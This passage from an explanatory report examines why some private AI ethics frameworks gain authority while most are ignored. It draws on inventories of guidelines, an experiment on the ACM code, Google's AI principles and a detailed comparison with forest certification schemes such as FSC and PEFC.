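# Why some private AI ethics frameworks gain authority while most are ignored

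## What is a private AI ethics framework, and what does it mean for one to have authority?

A private AI ethics framework is a set of principles, rules or procedures, written by a body other than a government, for building or using artificial intelligence. Companies, professional associations, campaign groups and standards organisations all write them. Most deal with some mix of fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and human oversight. A company can normally ignore one without breaking the law.

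Private rules can be binding. In The Regulatory Review's *Private Rules, Public Goods*, the political scientist Jessica Green describes how Walmart set sustainability standards for over two hundred products, which suppliers must meet to keep Walmart as a customer. Few AI frameworks are backed by that kind of pressure. Explaining why requires first distinguishing between the frameworks and defining what it would mean for one to work as a rule.

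### Four kinds of private framework

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) sorts the instruments of AI governance into seven types, from laws down to how-to guides. Four of these types cover most of what private bodies produce.

The loosest kind of framework is a statement of principles, such as *Ethically Aligned Design* from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards. These statements list values like well-being and accountability, and leave readers to work out how to apply them to a particular product.

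A management or process standard is more definite. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set up roles, risk processes and a loop of continuous improvement at each stage of AI development, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The standard applies to the organisation. As *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out, it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, so a company can meet it without anyone having tested a given model. Schiff sees a trade-off between requiring procedures and setting targets for results. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company followed a procedure, but procedures encourage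 box-ticking. Targets leave a company free to find its own method, but they can be hard to audit and easy to game.

In a certification scheme, an assessor checks whether a product, system, person or organisation meets set criteria and, if it does, issues a written statement saying so. IEEE runs such a scheme for AI, called CertifAIEd.

The last kind is a company's own policy, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The company writes the rules, must follow them and, unless it lets outsiders assess it, judges whether it has complied. Developers of the most advanced models publish a narrower version, the frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that a California statute, SB 53, has covered them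 since 1 January 2026.

Some voluntary texts are not private. The OECD AI Principles come from an intergovernmental organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Neither binds a company by itself, and people often cite both alongside private codes. But a government text has advantages that a campaign group's charter lacks, because officials can promote it, public purchasing can refer to it, and a legislature may later adopt it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes NIST's framework as a de facto reference, but that is weak evidence about what a private body could achieve with the same words.

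ISO is a borderline case. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and some are government agencies while others are private or mixed. Ha (2012), in *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance*, reports that Jason Morrison and Naomi Roht-Arriaza call ISO's standards "quasi-private" for this reason. ISO itself calls them "international standards" and reserves "private standards" for those set by others. But ISO is an independent, non-governmental organisation, so its standards count as private here, though its ties to governments may explain part of its success.

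### Authority and legitimacy

A framework has authority when the people it addresses treat it as binding and suffer some loss if they don't follow it. They might lose a contract, access to a market, or their reputation. Authority is distinct from legitimacy, which means that the relevant people accept that the body that issued the framework is entitled to make the rule.

Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, distinguishes authoritative institutions from voluntary ones by whether people substitute the institution's decision for their own evaluation of the situation. An institution has no meaningful authority over a firm that decides each time whether to comply. For example, an AI company that consults an ethics code before every launch, but follows it only when the schedule allows, is treating the code as advice.

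Many scholars, including Bernstein and Green, build legitimacy into the idea of authority. For Green, those who adopt a private rule regard its makers as legitimate. In practice, though, legitimacy and the power to make firms comply do not always go together. *The ethics of voluntary ethics standards* (von Kriegstein and MacDonald, 2024) divides the question of whether a standard is voluntary into two: whether a formal authority stands behind it, and whether a business can in fact refuse it. Governments issue guidelines and unenforced laws that firms can safely ignore, while private bodies can issue standards that firms cannot realistically refuse, which the paper calls quasi-mandatory. When the restaurant chain Chipotle announced that it would stop using genetically modified ingredients in its more than 2,200 restaurants, a supplier who saw nothing wrong with them had to change anyway or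 lose Chipotle's business. On Bernstein's stricter usage, this is commercial pressure, not authority. One advantage of the broader usage is that it leaves open whether the suppliers also thought the rule rightful, which can then be investigated.

An AI charter can have legitimacy without authority. Suppose two hundred companies and a dozen ministers endorse one, and everyone agrees that the group behind it was fit to write it. The charter still has no authority if no signatory changes a product, no customer asks about it, and nobody who breaks it loses anything.

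The opposite case is easy to find outside AI. Forest certification in the Brazilian Amazon costs more than most smallholders and forest communities can pay, and von Kriegstein and MacDonald cite research that some of these excluded producers arguably manage their forests very sustainably. If buyers require a certificate, these producers lose the sale whether or not they accept the scheme's right to set the terms. Something similar may happen in AI. Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the European Union, which has strong reasons to delegate the detailed technical rules on AI to private standards bodies even though those details are politically charged. Schiff worries that such delegation moves decisions from publicly accountable legislators to relatively opaque, and sometimes captured, committees. A developer might well follow the resulting standard because it carries legal weight, while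 denying that an engineering committee had the right to decide what fairness means.

Legitimacy is still useful because, as Bernstein notes, the other ways to secure compliance, coercion and inducement, are often scarce or expensive. This is especially true for a private body, which has no police and seldom has much money.

### Five levels of uptake

A company's "use" of a framework can range from citing it in a footnote to making compliance with it a condition of sale. Use can be divided into five levels, each requiring different evidence.

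| Level | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Someone mentions the framework | The reference itself, or a count of references |
| Adopted | An organisation publicly commits itself to the framework | A signature, a board decision, a published policy |
| Applied | Staff do something differently because of it | Internal records, altered designs, a delayed or cancelled release |
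| Verified | Someone outside the organisation has checked | An audit report or certificate that gives the assessor, the date and the scope |
| Required | A contract or law makes compliance a condition | The clause or statute, and cases in which a breach cost somebody something |

The first two levels are easy to observe because citations and signatures are public. Evidence for the third is scarcer. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot detect without inside information, such as whether a developer followed ethics principles and how extensively it tested a system. An organisation that adopts a framework on paper without changing its daily practice, which researchers call decoupling, therefore looks the same from outside as one that follows the framework.

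A framework also doesn't have to reach the levels in order. A small firm may apply a standard it never formally adopted, and a buyer may write a standard into a contract but never check whether the supplier follows it. "Required" is the level closest to authority, but only if somebody acts on a breach.

Private frameworks reach that top level by several routes. A dominant buyer can impose one, as Walmart did. Purchasing departments can also do it collectively. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues from earlier schemes in other sectors that AI certification could become effectively mandatory once large companies and public bodies favour suppliers that have it, though this is still a forecast. Standards are mostly voluntary, but they can also become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024)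 explains. The EU's AI Act takes a milder approach. Under Article 40, a system that meets a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal for the purpose, is presumed to conform to the law. Developers may prove conformity in other ways, but following the standard is easier. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself amount to compliance with the Act.

Green distinguishes two types of private authority, which fit these routes fairly well. Authority is delegated when states hand a task to private actors, and entrepreneurial when private actors write rules and persuade others to adopt them. Her example of entrepreneurial authority is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method of accounting for corporate emissions. Two non-governmental organisations created it, and it became the standard way for companies to report their emissions.

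### Who does what in certification

Verification has its own division of labour, and ISO and IEC maintain its official vocabulary. If a software company wants a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the company is the organisation under assessment and applies to a certifier. ISO and IEC are the standard-setters, which wrote the requirements but do not certify anyone. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes the process for management systems in general. The certifier compares the company's written policies with the requirements, audits whether the company carries them out, issues a certificate for a stated scope and keeps auditing afterwards. The scope matters because a certificate for one business unit is no evidence about the others.

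An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. For this certificate, a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers must be able to do. The whole process is for a buyer or an official who cannot inspect the company and relies on the certificate instead.

Strictly speaking, no one accredits the accreditors. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own conformity to a further ISO/IEC standard, and many submit to assessment by their peers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) allows that an accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts, scheme owners or market acceptance. An accreditor's authority, like a framework's, therefore ultimately depends on whether enough people treat its judgments as settling the matter.

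The same vocabulary sorts assessments by who performs them.

- In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or its own product. A statement on that footing is a declaration. Hiring a consultant changes nothing if the consultant works under the organisation's control.
- In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest as a user. The usual case is a customer who audits a supplier, but ISO and IEC also place consumer groups and regulators here.
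- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Only this kind can lead to certification.

An AI developer that tests its own model against its own safety policy and publishes the results has made a declaration, no matter how thorough the tests are. A bank that examines a vendor's model before buying it is a second party.

Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can pull a bad product from the market. Cihon and colleagues doubt that after-the-fact liability is enough for high-risk AI, because the first failure could be catastrophic. Third-party assessment also has weaknesses. The assessed business usually pays for it, and one organisation can end up holding roles that were meant to be separate. Cihon and colleagues found a Danish labelling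 programme, then in development, in which a single organisation dependent on certification fees would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits.

A certificate also guarantees less than many buyers assume. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance it conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A certificate's force comes from the certifier's power to suspend or withdraw it, and from how much the holder would lose if that happened.

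### Why researchers look to forestry, trade and ISO

AI certificates are too new to have much of a record. Timber, coffee and factory management have had private standards for decades, and scholars have studied at length which of those standards became established.

The situations are also alike in two important ways. First, many of the writers Ha reviews say private standards arose because production had spread across borders and states could not or would not regulate it. After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio failed to produce a binding forest convention, campaigners and companies set up the Forest Stewardship Council. Bernstein and Cashore (2007) identify schemes of this kind, which they call non-state market-driven systems, as the strongest form of private regulation because the schemes track responsibly made goods along the supply chain and use the market to encourage compliance. Second,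 buyers cannot see the quality at issue. They cannot tell from a plank how the forester treated the forest, or from a chatbot's answer how carefully its developer tested it. Cihon and colleagues turn to research on ISO's quality and environmental standards for this reason.

Auld, Casovan and colleagues extended the comparison to AI in 2022. They distinguished three ways firms and campaigners use private standards: to prevent state regulation, to push the state towards particular rules, or to show it what rules might look like. They judged that AI standards mostly belonged to the second group. Two of the four worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which was developing its own AI certificate. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, prefer precedents from earlier digital technologies and conclude that voluntary consensus standards are the most promising "second-best" way to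 govern AI.

None of these precedents governed anything that changes as quickly as AI. A forest inspector can return after a year to much the same trees, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. Cihon and colleagues therefore concluded that certification should cover what changes slowly, such as how an organisation trains and governs its developers, and that the technical criteria will need repeated rewriting.

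## How many AI ethics frameworks are there, and were most of them really ignored?

Published counts range from about 80 documents to more than 1,000, depending on when the researchers looked and what they included. A fair estimate for statements of principle from public and private bodies combined is "several hundred", the figure in Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*.

It is harder to tell whether most of them were ignored. Few contain any means of enforcement, and the best-known experiment on an ethics code found no effect on developers' decisions. But researchers have seldom checked who used a document after it was published, so the claim that most were ignored is based largely on a lack of evidence that they were used.

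### Counting the documents

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch began a public list of AI ethics guidelines in April 2019. The list had 83 entries when the group published an interim review, *Ethical AI guidelines*, later that year. The information page of AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) gives the total as 173, while the AlgorithmWatch front page gives 167. The list leaves out laws. The group stopped accepting entries in April 2024 because it could not afford the upkeep.

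Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched more systematically and found 84 documents. Two researchers independently coded the ethical terms in those documents and identified 11 principles, of which transparency was the most common (described in Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*). Schiff and co-authors counted more than 80 documents since 2016 (cited in Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*). They also compared documents from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021). *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, 2023) reports on a review of 200 guidelines.

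Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted a broader category, "soft law", which covers programmes that create substantial expectations but that a government cannot directly enforce. It includes private standards and official recommendations as well as principles. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. The public sector alone created 36%.

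These counts mostly cover documents written before today's chatbots. Two newer collections are larger, but they also include laws. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) lists 734 policy instruments up to 2024. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

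| Inventory | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | 2020 | Ethics guidelines, without laws | 167 or 173 |
| Jobin and colleagues | 2019 | Ethics guidelines | 84 |
| Gutierrez and Marchant | Covers 2001–2019 | Soft-law programmes | 634 |
| Corrêa | 2023 | Guidelines and recommendations | 200 |
| Igarapé Institute | 2025 | Policy instruments, with laws and national strategies | 734 |
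| AGORA | 2026 | Laws, standards and other documents | More than 1,000 |

Much of the increase in the table since 2019 comes from wider definitions and government activity, so the table does not measure the growth of private ethics codes. In the Igarapé data, governments lead most of the initiatives, and only 81 of the 734 entries are voluntary commitments.

Two of the inventories also looked for enforcement. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of AlgorithmWatch's more than 160 documents, or about 6%. The standard was lenient, since AlgorithmWatch would call a company's guidelines binding if an ethics board or ombudsperson could at least question the company's decisions. Gutierrez and Marchant found a much higher share, with about 30% of their programmes publicly mentioning enforcement or implementation. They counted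 any committee, indicator or internal procedure for carrying out a programme, whereas AlgorithmWatch asked whether the issuer could make anyone comply.

On either measure, most of the documents lack enforcement mechanisms. This doesn't show whether anyone followed the documents, because a company may follow a code that carries no penalty or disregard one that comes with an ombudsperson.

### Do codes change what developers decide?

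*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is the most direct test. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

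All participants then answered 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. One was about taking company data home on a personal drive, and another was about writing software to cheat an emissions test. For each, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among students or professionals. The result held when the researchers excluded the students who had barely looked at the background material.

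Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), concluded from this that ethics codes have almost no effect. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the comparison group had also been told that the company cared about ethics. The study therefore measured only what the text of the code adds to a general appeal. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code picked one of the two answers, compared with 46% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this size. The participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. They also stood to lose nothing by departing from the code, so the experiment tested it as advice rather than as a rule with authority.

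McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect. In their own study, nineteen students recognised the emissions dilemma as the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them said they would write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing. The researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

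The experiment still influences claims about AI ethics frameworks. In 2025, Carroll and colleagues wrote that there was limited evidence of frameworks changing how AI systems are designed, citing a later version of Hagendorff's paper. Some of the confidence that principles do nothing therefore traces back to one study of 168 people.

Few experiments have followed it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. Only two used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews.

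Before about 2022, many developers in those interviews said they had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and few had used the tools that researchers showed them. Since 2023, more have reported dedicated jobs, routine documentation and set procedures for testing fairness. The 26 practitioners whom one researcher interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development.

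In the review, practitioners in the United States and Britain often first encountered AI ethics through their own company's policies, and Europeans often did so through data protection law. Charters from outside private bodies seldom appear as a first source. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, a voluntary text that does appear, came from a government. This pattern is consistent with people paying attention to rules from someone with power over their work, although the studies were not designed to trace the influence of particular documents. The evidence is also slanted. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than most, only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

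Other recent work is less encouraging. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), which asked participants about autonomous driving, agrees with earlier findings that practitioners accept that AI ethics matters but do not account for it in their work. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries. Respondents widely recognised transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

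### From principles to tools

Developers usually need something more concrete than a principle, such as a checklist, a software library or a course. The OECD keeps a catalogue of such aids. Papademas and colleagues analysed the 938 aids it listed in July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, the kind of certificate a later section examines.

Tools for transparency are the most common, followed by those for fairness and robustness. Few deal with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability, and training materials are the rarest type. The trust marks focus much more on testing and monitoring finished systems than on design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues suggest that toolmakers have concentrated on what is easiest to measure or most in demand, so a principle can appear in every charter and still have few tools for applying it.

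The catalogue does not establish how much the tools are used. The study counted how many tools exist, so a library that thousands of teams run every day counts the same as one that nobody has opened. It also adopted the OECD's labels without rechecking them.

### Seven statements on the levels of uptake

The table places seven texts on the five levels of uptake from the previous section (cited, adopted, applied, verified, required). Five are well-known statements of principle, one is a professional code and one, included for contrast, is a practical guidebook. Each entry gives the highest level for which there is public evidence, so the real level could be higher.

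| Statement | Issuer and date | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Declaration | Amnesty International and Access Now, 2018 | Cited | Part of the debate on discrimination by machine learning; evidence of use inside companies is lacking |
| Ethically Aligned Design | IEEE, 2016 and 2019 | Cited | Haas and Gießler wrote in 2020 that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement IEEE's guidelines |
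| Asilomar Principles | Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Adopted, loosely | Endorsements from corporate leaders, academics and civil society groups |
| Tenets | Partnership on AI, 2016 | Adopted | Common principles of an alliance of large technology companies |
| Code of Ethics | ACM, revised 2018 | Adopted | The society's own code; no effect found in the one experiment |
| AI Principles | Google, 2018 | Applied, then cut back | Google gave them as a reason for leaving a contract bid |
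| People + AI Guidebook | Google | Applied | Practitioners say it brought overlooked risks to light |

No public evidence places any of the seven at the level of "verified" or "required". The Asilomar Principles come from a campaign group concerned with risks from advanced technology, and they are easy to endorse because nobody checks what endorsers do afterwards. Many IEEE members work at the companies that Haas and Gießler named, but this did not make the IEEE's guidelines company policy. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment knew of the ACM and knew that it had a code, and developers can hardly treat a code as binding if they don't know it exists.

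The guidebook is the least abstract document in the table and one of only two that show signs of being used. It gives designers and product teams instructions, and Deng and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners said it helped them see risks to customers that they had missed.

Google's AI principles arose from an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. Google did not renew the contract, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), and in June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that included a list of applications the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms.

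The protest, rather than the principles, led Google to end its Maven work, and it also led Google to adopt the principles. Better evidence of the principles' influence came that October, when Google withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. It may have withdrawn because of the principles, or it may have cited them because they were a more attractive explanation than the missing certifications.

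On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work consistent with what users want, its duties to society, human rights and the generally accepted rules of international law. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the new approach in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

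The change makes the principles much harder to break. An outsider could, in theory, catch Google building a weapon, but it is far harder to show that oversight was not "appropriate". Google could make the change alone because the pledge was its own policy, and no customer or regulator had to agree. The old pledge still gave critics a definite standard to cite, though they could not keep it in force. Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google that compared the revision with the 2018 commitments and called the new language vague. AlgorithmWatch had argued that such vows are not meaningless, because employees, campaigners and academics can try to hold a company to them.

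### Why influence is hard to measure

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect on whether a framework was ignored, but also the weakest. An inventory cites every document it lists, so each one has at least one citation. Scholars also cite charters to criticise them, so a charter can be widely cited because it failed.

Outsiders mostly can't see how companies use these frameworks internally, so estimates of their use can be too low or too high. A team may have dropped a product after reading a charter without saying so publicly, or it may describe ordinary engineering in ethical terms because an interviewer asked about ethics.

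Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, show how hard it is to tell whether a framework has been ignored. They studied 40,079 files of standing instructions that programmers give to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. They used language models to find statements that match Australia's AI Ethics Principles, and human readers checked samples of the results. They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the software projects.

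This is a high level of agreement with a voluntary text, but the matching statements are often rules such as "get a person's approval first" or "report honestly what you did", which a careful programmer might write without having read any ethics charter. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matches may reflect good engineering. The instructions also mostly concern the developers and maintainers around the agent, and rarely the wider society that public frameworks aim to protect. The study did not test whether the agents obey the instructions. So even working files, which outsiders almost never see, can show only that instructions agree with a set of principles, not that the principles caused the agreement.

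The last difficulty is that a framework's influence may be delayed. Gasser describes several hundred ethics initiatives followed by hundreds of legislative and regulatory ones, a sequence that suggests the first may have led to the second. AlgorithmWatch argues that guidelines shape expectations about a technology. For example, companies and institutions now discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce an AI system. On this view, a charter that no company followed could still have mattered if the people who wrote it later advised a ministry or sat on a standards committee.

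It is hard to tell whether a charter influenced a law, because the same people, scandals and research shaped both. Gasser finds that policymakers exchange many ideas through workshops, expert networks, lobbying and informal calls, and much of this exchange leaves no public record. Tracing a legal clause to a particular charter would require successive drafts, committee minutes and interviews with the people who wrote the law. The inventories contain only the finished texts, so they cannot show which forgotten charters influenced legislation.

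## How did forest certification gain authority, and where did it fall short?

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gained much of its authority through retailers. Campaigners pressed well-known retailers to stop selling wood from badly managed forests. The retailers promised to favour certified wood, which gave their suppliers a commercial reason to get certified. In some countries the large forest companies accepted the FSC's rules. But many small landowners and much of the American industry backed rival schemes, and certification spread least in the tropical countries whose forests the founders had most wanted to protect.

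### Why campaigners turned to the market

Campaigners first sought action from governments, but the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, declined to act on labelling, and the 1992 Earth Summit failed to produce the binding convention they wanted. Some groups also organised boycotts of tropical wood. These worried other campaigners, because a government that can't sell its timber has an incentive to clear the forest and use the land for something else (Cashore, Gale and colleagues, 2006, *Confronting Sustainability*). A label would let buyers choose tropical wood from well-run forests instead.

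Trade law also favored private certification. In the early 1990s, Austria passed laws that required labels on tropical timber and raised import tariffs. Bartley's *Rules without Rights* describes how the government repealed them once it became clear that other countries would challenge them as discriminatory trade barriers. The government then gave about $1.2 million to the emerging FSC. Trade rules bound governments but did not apply directly to private bodies, so a private body could set up a labeling scheme that a government could not safely impose by law.

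People who already sold or certified "sustainable" wood wanted a common standard too. The Good Wood scheme, which Friends of the Earth ran in Britain from 1987, had trouble tracking its timber. The Rainforest Alliance, a New York campaign group, had begun certifying forests in 1989, and several other certifiers were about to enter the market. Certified wood risked ending up like organic food, which had many labels that all made the same claim based on slightly different criteria.

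An interim board consulted around the world for 18 months before the FSC held its founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993. The FSC is private in that no state gave it the power to make rules, but the Austrian, Swiss, Dutch, British and Mexican governments helped pay for the consultations.

### How the FSC works

The FSC is a membership organisation that governments can't join. Its members are divided into economic, environmental and social chambers, which have equal votes. Forest managers and certifiers sit in the economic chamber, while unions, indigenous peoples and development agencies sit in the social one. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half, however many members each group has. A resolution needs at least 67% of the total vote, so in practice it needs substantial support in all three chambers.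 Bernstein and Cashore, in a paper reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011), say the chambers are meant to prevent business from dominating.

Ten principles set out what a certified forest manager must do. They include obeying the law, establishing clear long-term rights to the land, respecting indigenous peoples' rights, supporting workers and local communities, and conserving biodiversity. By 2006, 56 criteria spelled these out. Even the criteria are too general to apply directly to a particular forest, so national and regional groups write indicators to suit local conditions. Where no group has finished its indicators, the certifier uses its own.

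*Social and Political Dimensions of Forest Certification* (Meidinger, Elliott and Oesten, 2002) describes the steps of a typical audit. The forest manager and the certifier first discuss what would have to change and agree on a price. A team with several kinds of expertise then visits the forest, consults local people and drafts a report, which two or three independent specialists review. The certifier can approve the forest, approve it on condition that the manager corrects faults by a deadline, require the corrections before approval, or refuse. A certificate normally lasts five years, with follow-up audits during that time.

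The FSC accredits certifiers itself, so it can directly sanction careless ones. But Meidinger and colleagues note that the usual doubts about certifiers paid by their clients still apply.

The forest audit is of little use to a shopper unless someone can trace the wood from the forest to the shelf. Companies along the way, such as sawmills, manufacturers and wholesalers, therefore need a chain-of-custody certificate to handle wood that will carry the FSC's logo. About 2,500 firms held one by 2002. Paper is harder to trace because it can combine fibre from many sources, so the FSC allows its logo on paper that contains a large enough share of certified fibre, even if the rest comes from uncertified forests.

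### How pressure reached forest owners

Retailers are better targets for a protest than forest owners, because few people could name the company that cut the wood in their kitchen. Bartley describes how large chains took a growing share of sales in the 1980s and 1990s while companies came to depend more on the value of their brands. Campaigners could damage a brand by linking it to a destroyed forest. The Rainforest Action Network, for example, campaigned against Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, over wood from old-growth forests.

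The retailers' promises followed. Press reports listed in Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2003), in *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry*, date the main American ones:

- Home Depot made a move in 1999 that pushed certification.
- The house builders Centex and Kaufman agreed in March 2000 not to buy endangered wood. Announcements by home builders that spring headed off nationwide protests.
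- Lowe's, another home-improvement chain, announced in August 2000 that it would stop selling products from endangered forests.

According to Bartley, B&Q in Britain, Ikea, the French furniture chain Maisons du Monde, and the office suppliers Staples and Office Depot were also promoting FSC certification in their supply chains by the early 2010s.

For the FSC to gain authority over forest owners, these promises had to make uncertified suppliers lose some business, and this was the weakest part of the scheme. Home Depot hoped that its purchasing policy would raise standards across the industry, but most of its suppliers rejected FSC certification, and a retailer can't easily drop most of its suppliers. The house builders had promised only to give preference to certified wood, which left them free to buy other wood when they needed it.

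The threat influenced exporters more. Cashore, Gale and colleagues report that in Eastern Europe, active support for the FSC accompanied efforts to enter Western European markets. Producers with no customers there yet could not rely on existing relationships to win orders.

Pressure to certify can also come from the associations through which many small owners sell their timber. If an association makes certification a condition of membership or sale, an owner who refuses may lose that route to market, as Gulbrandsen (2005) points out in *The Effectiveness of Non-State Governance Schemes*. This can bring in thousands of owners whom no retailer has ever contacted, but the association chooses the scheme, and it may not choose the FSC.

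### Where owners accepted the FSC and where they did not

In *Governing through markets* (2004), Cashore, Auld and Newsom followed the contest between the FSC and its rivals in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Their earlier article, *Forest certification (eco-labeling) programs and their policy-making authority* (2003), compared eight regions of North America and Europe and found that the FSC and its rivals won or lost the support of companies and landowners differently in each.

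In Sweden, forest certification divided large companies and small owners. Two environmental groups, WWF Sweden and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, began drafting criteria for forestry in 1994, and a formal FSC working group followed in 1996. According to Gulbrandsen, the environmental groups largely set its agenda. The large companies accepted this, but the associations of small owners resented it. The associations also objected to the strict environmental rules and were unsure whether small owners could get certified as a group. The main dispute was over the demands of the Sámi, an indigenous people who herd reindeer in the forests of northern Sweden. These demands mostly affected small owners, so the companies had little reason to oppose them. The owners' associations left the working group together, and by the end of 1997 the remaining members had agreed on a Swedish standard.

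In Norway, where small owners hold almost all of the forest, the owners acted first. Their federation ran a project called Living Forests from 1995 to 1998 with Norske Skog, the country's one major pulp and paper company. Environmental groups, labour organisations and two ministries took part, but the industry had set the terms. The project considered the FSC among other options, and its standard ended up in the rival European scheme described below.

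Gulbrandsen concludes that environmental groups do better when they lead from the start. The comparison between Norway and Sweden can't fully establish this, because the countries differed both in who began the process and in who owned the forests. A Norwegian process led by WWF might have lost the small owners just as the Swedish one did. Participation in certification was high in both countries, so Norwegian owners were willing to accept private rules, provided they had a large say in writing them.

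Drawing on the 2004 book, Gulbrandsen notes that owners tend to leave a process in which they have no real power to decide, and that many reject standards they find demanding or intrusive. Similarly, leading Canadian companies in British Columbia and the Maritime provinces backed away from the FSC. They already worked under strict government rules, and environmental groups had sought to tighten the private standard further. The firms that could most easily have met a moderate standard therefore had little to gain from joining.

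### The rival schemes

Industry groups criticised the FSC as expensive and too close to environmental campaigners, and they set up alternatives. In *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, Levin, Cashore and Koppell summarise a three-phase theory in which such a split is likely when a scheme does not relax its standards for firms that have yet to join.

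In the United States, the American Forest & Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and made participation a condition of membership from 1995. Its staff wrote most of the first standards and used focus groups to test which rules the public would find credible. At first, a company needed only a first-party declaration of compliance, in the form of a letter from its chief executive.

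SFI then became more like the FSC. It introduced optional third-party audits and gave outsiders two-thirds of the seats on the board that oversees the standard. But in 2002 the association still supplied about five-sixths of that board's funding. The companies also had considerable control over who audited them and what happened to the findings.

European forest owners, many with small holdings, wanted a scheme that suited family forests. In 1998–99, national forestry groups set up Pan European Forest Certification, now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). The FSC starts from one set of global principles, whereas PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its requirements and gives them a common international label. By late 2005 it had endorsed standards in 20 countries. SFI later joined, so an American company could use the industry's own scheme and still have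 international recognition.

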